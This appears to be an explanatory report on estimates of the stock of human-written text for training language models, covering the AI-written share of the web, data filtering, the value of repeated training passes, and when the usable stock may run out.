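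AI-written pages increasingly complicate estimates of human text. Visokay and colleagues examined 5.1 million Common Crawl pages and estimated that 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The August share was 33% for English-only pages and about 6% on government and university sites.

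*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing on only 10% of English pages in July 2026, using the same archive. This estimate is probably lower partly because it is the share of pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues combined two detectors and corrected for the detectors' errors, including missed AI text. Bestvater and colleagues found such signs on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release.

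AI writing had little effect on the count in early 2024, when the rates reported by Visokay and colleagues imply a share of about 7%, but it has had a much larger effect on growth since then. If the number of pages grew by 10% a year, the fastest rate in the researchers' range, the total would have risen by about 26% by August 2026, but the number without AI text would have risen by only about 3%. With slower growth, that number would have fallen. The stock of human text may not have shrunk, because some pages with AI text are human writing that an AI only edited, and archived copies of older pages survive. But it is probably growing more slowly than the web as a whole.

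## From web text to 300 trillion usable tokens, and why the figure rose

Developers discard much of the text they collect from the web, but they can train on the rest more than once. Villalobos and colleagues therefore adjusted their raw stock of 510 trillion tokens in two ways. They estimated that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. They also estimated that training on this text several times was worth having three to five times as much of it. The midpoints of these ranges, measured in ratios, are 20% and 3.9:

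510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

Only about 100 trillion of these tokens are distinct text. The other 300 trillion represent the value of repetition.

### How much web text is good enough

The argument for counting ordinary web pages came mainly from RefinedWeb, the cleaned Common Crawl collection that Villalobos and colleagues also used for their word frequencies. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) compares models with 1 and 3 billion parameters trained on several web collections and on the Pile. Filtering and removing duplicates both improved the results significantly. Models trained only on RefinedWeb matched OpenAI's GPT-3 series, even though RefinedWeb leaves out the curated sources in the Pile. This result undercut the 2022 assumption that books, papers and code had to make up a fixed part of any good dataset.

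The evidence that 10% to 40% of web text is usable was thinner. Villalobos and colleagues say RefinedWeb's filters removed only about 30% of the text, which would leave 70%, well above that range. They relied more on *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which ranked passages by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts them. Models trained on the middle half of the ranking, which excludes the text that is easiest and hardest to predict, scored about 1% better than models trained on everything, and models trained on the middle 30% did almost as well.

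Villalobos and colleagues derived a usable share of 10% from this experiment because they thought Marion and colleagues had filtered Common Crawl down to 20% of its size and then discarded half of what remained. But the 20% was a random sample that Marion and colleagues took to save computing power, so it does not reflect the quality of the text. Their result supports keeping 30% to 50% of text that has already passed a basic filter.

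Later filters give better support for the low end of the 10% to 40% range. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several standard filters to Common Crawl text. A reproduction of RefinedWeb's filters kept 13% of the tokens, and the stricter recipe for the DCLM-Baseline dataset kept 2.1%. Much of the loss came from the English filter, which alone kept only 28%. Of the English text, RefinedWeb's filters kept about 46% and DCLM-Baseline's about 7%. These shares are the fairer comparison, because the raw stock includes all languages and a developer can use good text in any of them. The first is above the range and the second is below it, although the 7% also reflects the removal of duplicates.

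The share also depends on how carefully developers filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mixture of 13.73 trillion unique tokens, with web data drawn from 245 billion raw pages. That page count almost exactly matches Villalobos and colleagues' estimate for Google's entire index. At the page length they use, 245 billion pages would hold about 430 trillion tokens, so the mixture equals about 3% of the raw text, though the count may include many repeat visits to the same pages. Beam's developers sorted pages by subject before filtering them. Common filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the text about science, code and mathematics, a loss of 1.8 trillion tokens.

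### Bigger budgets favour looser filters

A developer who can process only a small part of the web should choose the best part. With more computing power, the developer can either repeat that part many times or add lower-quality text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) compares the two approaches. As Mohri and colleagues summarise it, repeating heavily filtered text can work better when computing power is limited, but the paper's conclusions about large computing budgets are speculative. They also cite Goyal and others (2024), who found that looser filters work best with large computing budgets in models that handle both images and text.

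*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that with little training computation, the best choice was the top 3% of an already filtered pool. At 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla, the predicted best choice was the top 10% of one pool and the top 30% of another. For the first of these two pools, the best share grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.14. Extending that curve to 5 × 10²⁸ operations, where Villalobos and colleagues expected text to run out, gives about 60%. If RefinedWeb's filters keep 46% of the English text, keeping 60% of that leaves about 28% of the original, which is within the 2024 range. But this estimate extends the curve by almost six powers of ten and ignores the size of the pool.

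Mohri and colleagues tested whether developers would eventually need to filter web text at all. They trained models on small samples of Common Crawl, repeating the data as many times as was useful. On a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters did better, after enough training, with the unfiltered text than with any of five filtered versions. Even adding documents with their words in random order improved a model of this size after enough training. The researchers suggest that such documents still show which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris".

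Mohri and colleagues predicted from experiments with larger samples that training on a full pool of 240 trillion tokens would start to give better results than training on its RefinedWeb-filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 20 times the computation at which Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock, so filtering should still help when the stock runs out. The experiments mainly measured how well models predicted English text, and the small samples contained few duplicates.

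The 10% to 40% range therefore remains reasonable, but it describes a choice developers make with a given budget. For training runs large enough to exhaust the stock, the upper half is more plausible.

### What another pass is worth

Villalobos and colleagues relied on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) for the value of training on the same text more than once. Muennighoff's team trained more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters. One model made four passes through 44 billion tokens, and its final error was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size that made one pass through 178 billion tokens.

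Muennighoff and colleagues described the declining value of repetition with a formula:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the amount of distinct text, R the number of passes after the first, and D′ the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful. The constant R\*, which they estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repetition loses value. Four passes in total are as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and more passes can never raise that multiple above 16.

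Villalobos and colleagues summarised the maximum gain as 3 to 15 times, then lowered the upper limit to 5 because a gain of 15 would take an impractical number of passes. They noted that developers typically made one to four passes. But the formula requires almost six for a gain of 5, so even the reduced limit assumed more repetition than usual.

Two studies from 2026 found repetition less valuable in some settings. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues pointed out that under the 2023 formula extra passes can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model can start to memorise its training text and get worse at predicting new text, and larger models do this sooner. The researchers added a penalty that grows with the number of repeated passes and with the size of the model relative to the amount of distinct text it is trained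 on.

Lovelace and colleagues then trained the models that each formula recommended. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the 2023 formula called for 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new one called for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 on new text, against 19.3 for the smaller one (lower is better). In all three comparisons, the new formula recommended three to five passes and gave the best result. However, they also found that much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small during training, reduced the penalty by about 70%. Better training methods could therefore make more passes worthwhile.

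Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition by finding how much fresh text would give the same error. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. At up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes. Counting the first pass in full and later passes at half, five passes are worth 3 times the distinct text, and ten are worth 5.5 times.

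Both ends of the 2024 range are therefore plausible. A gain near 3 fits compute-optimal training, which the main 2024 forecast assumed, and a gain of 5 fits heavily overtrained models. Using 3 instead of 3.9 lowers the effective stock from about 400 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion.

These experiments were far smaller than the training run they help to predict. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 400 trillion tokens would have 20 trillion parameters, over 2,000 times as many as the largest model in any of the three studies. However, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes barely changed when the amount of distinct text grew in proportion to the model's size, which makes the extrapolation somewhat safer.

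### 300 trillion or 400 trillion?

Epoch AI announced an effective stock "on the order of 300 trillion tokens", while the paper gives about 400 trillion in 2028, when the largest dataset would equal the stock. Growth could explain the difference, because 300 trillion tokens growing by 7% a year would reach about 390 trillion in four years.

Multiplying the paper's middle values gives 400 trillion tokens for 2024, not the headline 300 trillion, and growth does not explain the difference. The headline figure may be rounded. It is also easier to defend, because the raw stock includes repeated text that the adjustment for usable text does not remove. If 24% to 40% of the raw stock is repeated, as studies of Common Crawl suggest, removing the repeated text lowers the product to between 240 and 300 trillion.

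Most of the uncertainty comes from the raw stock. If the three ranges are independent log-normal 95% intervals, which the paper does not state for the gain from repetition, their product has a 90% interval of about 105 to 1,480 trillion tokens, against the published 100 to 1,000 trillion. Knowing the raw stock exactly would narrow this to about 210 to 730 trillion, while knowing both the usable share and the gain from repetition exactly would narrow it only to about 120 to 1,270 trillion. A reliable count of Google's index would therefore improve the estimate more than further experiments on filtering or repetition.

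### What changed between the two estimates

The 2022 median estimates were 9 trillion words of high-quality text, or about 11 trillion tokens, and 741 trillion words of all general text, or about 930 trillion tokens. In tokens, the two versions compare as follows.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All text counted | 930 trillion tokens | 510 trillion tokens |
| Share counted as usable | 1.2% | 20% |
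| Distinct usable text | 11 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
| Gain from repetition | not counted | 3.9 times |
| Effective stock | 11 trillion tokens | 400 trillion tokens (published as 300 trillion) |

The figure rose because the researchers counted a much larger share of ordinary web text as usable and then added the value of repetition. Their estimate of the total amount of text fell by almost half. The 1.2% is only a ratio of two separate estimates, since in 2022 the researchers estimated the high-quality stock by adding up books, papers and code.

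Epoch AI gave the same two reasons in its announcement, but the figures there produce less than the new estimate of 300 trillion tokens. It started with about 10 trillion tokens and multiplied by 5 for filtered web data and by 2 to 5 for repetition, which gives 100 to 250 trillion. The paper's middle values imply that web data increased the distinct usable text about ninefold. The announcement therefore understates the change in how the researchers treated web data, which was the larger of the two changes.

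The later experiments support the direction of both changes. They also show that text that weakens a small model can help a large one, so the 2022 split between good and bad text was too rigid.

### When the new stock would run out

Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate was that developers would exhaust the effective stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. If developers overtrained their models by a factor of five, the median moved to 2027. The forecast gave equal weight to a projection of past dataset growth and one based on computing power. The largest datasets in early 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years, which agrees with the 2028 median.

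These dates refer to the effective stock, so they already assume that developers train on the same text several times. A developer would run out of new usable text earlier. Datasets that grow by a factor of 2.4 a year take about a year and a half to grow by a factor of 3.9, so the same trend would use all 100 trillion distinct tokens by about late 2026.

Datasets kept growing after they passed the 2022 estimate. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, both released in April 2025. Qwen3's total is 2.4 times the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3, which Meta had released a year earlier. That increase matches the annual growth rate in the 2024 paper. Qwen3's dataset is also more than three times the stock of high-quality text that the researchers had expected developers to exhaust in 2024. Developers exceeded that estimate largely by using the web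 text that the 2022 method had left out.

Other disclosed datasets are smaller. Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5 used 23 trillion tokens and Moonshot's Kimi K2 used 16 trillion, both in the summer of 2025, and Beam's mixture of November 2026 has fewer unique tokens than Llama 3's total. Continued growth of 2.4 times a year from Qwen3 would have produced a dataset of about 86 trillion tokens by April 2026. Public figures cannot rule out a dataset of that size, because some leading developers do not report how much data they use.

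Epoch AI's table contains one much larger number, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but lists only 23 trillion for gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released the same day. The larger figure is probably an estimate based on computing power, and such an estimate would count every pass over the same text. Reported totals for other models can also include repeated or AI-generated text, and Llama 4's may include images, so these totals are upper limits on the distinct human text that developers used.

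### Images, video and synthetic data

In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images were equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, and concluded that adding them would not change the forecast much. Two months later, Epoch AI included both in its report on the limits to scaling and estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030.

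The central estimate for images and video was about 400 trillion tokens, based on roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, at 22 tokens per image or second. The top of the range requires several generous assumptions at once. Epoch AI's illustration starts with 2 quadrillion text tokens and 4 quadrillion visual tokens, doubles the total by 2030, and removes 80% as low quality. Ten passes through the remaining 2.4 quadrillion give more than 20 quadrillion. Using the value Chai and Xiong measured for ten passes in heavily overtrained models would lower this to about 13 quadrillion. It is also unclear how much a second of video teaches a model about language.

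Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, kept the estimated stock of public human text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and warned that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. But it predicted that data as a whole would not run out by then. Images, audio and video might increase the public stock tenfold or more, if training on them improved useful abilities enough to justify the cost.

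The report also gave more weight to synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate for training. Such data works best where a computer can check the answers, as with software that must pass tests. Training DeepSeek's R1 model to reason through problems step by step required an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of its own.
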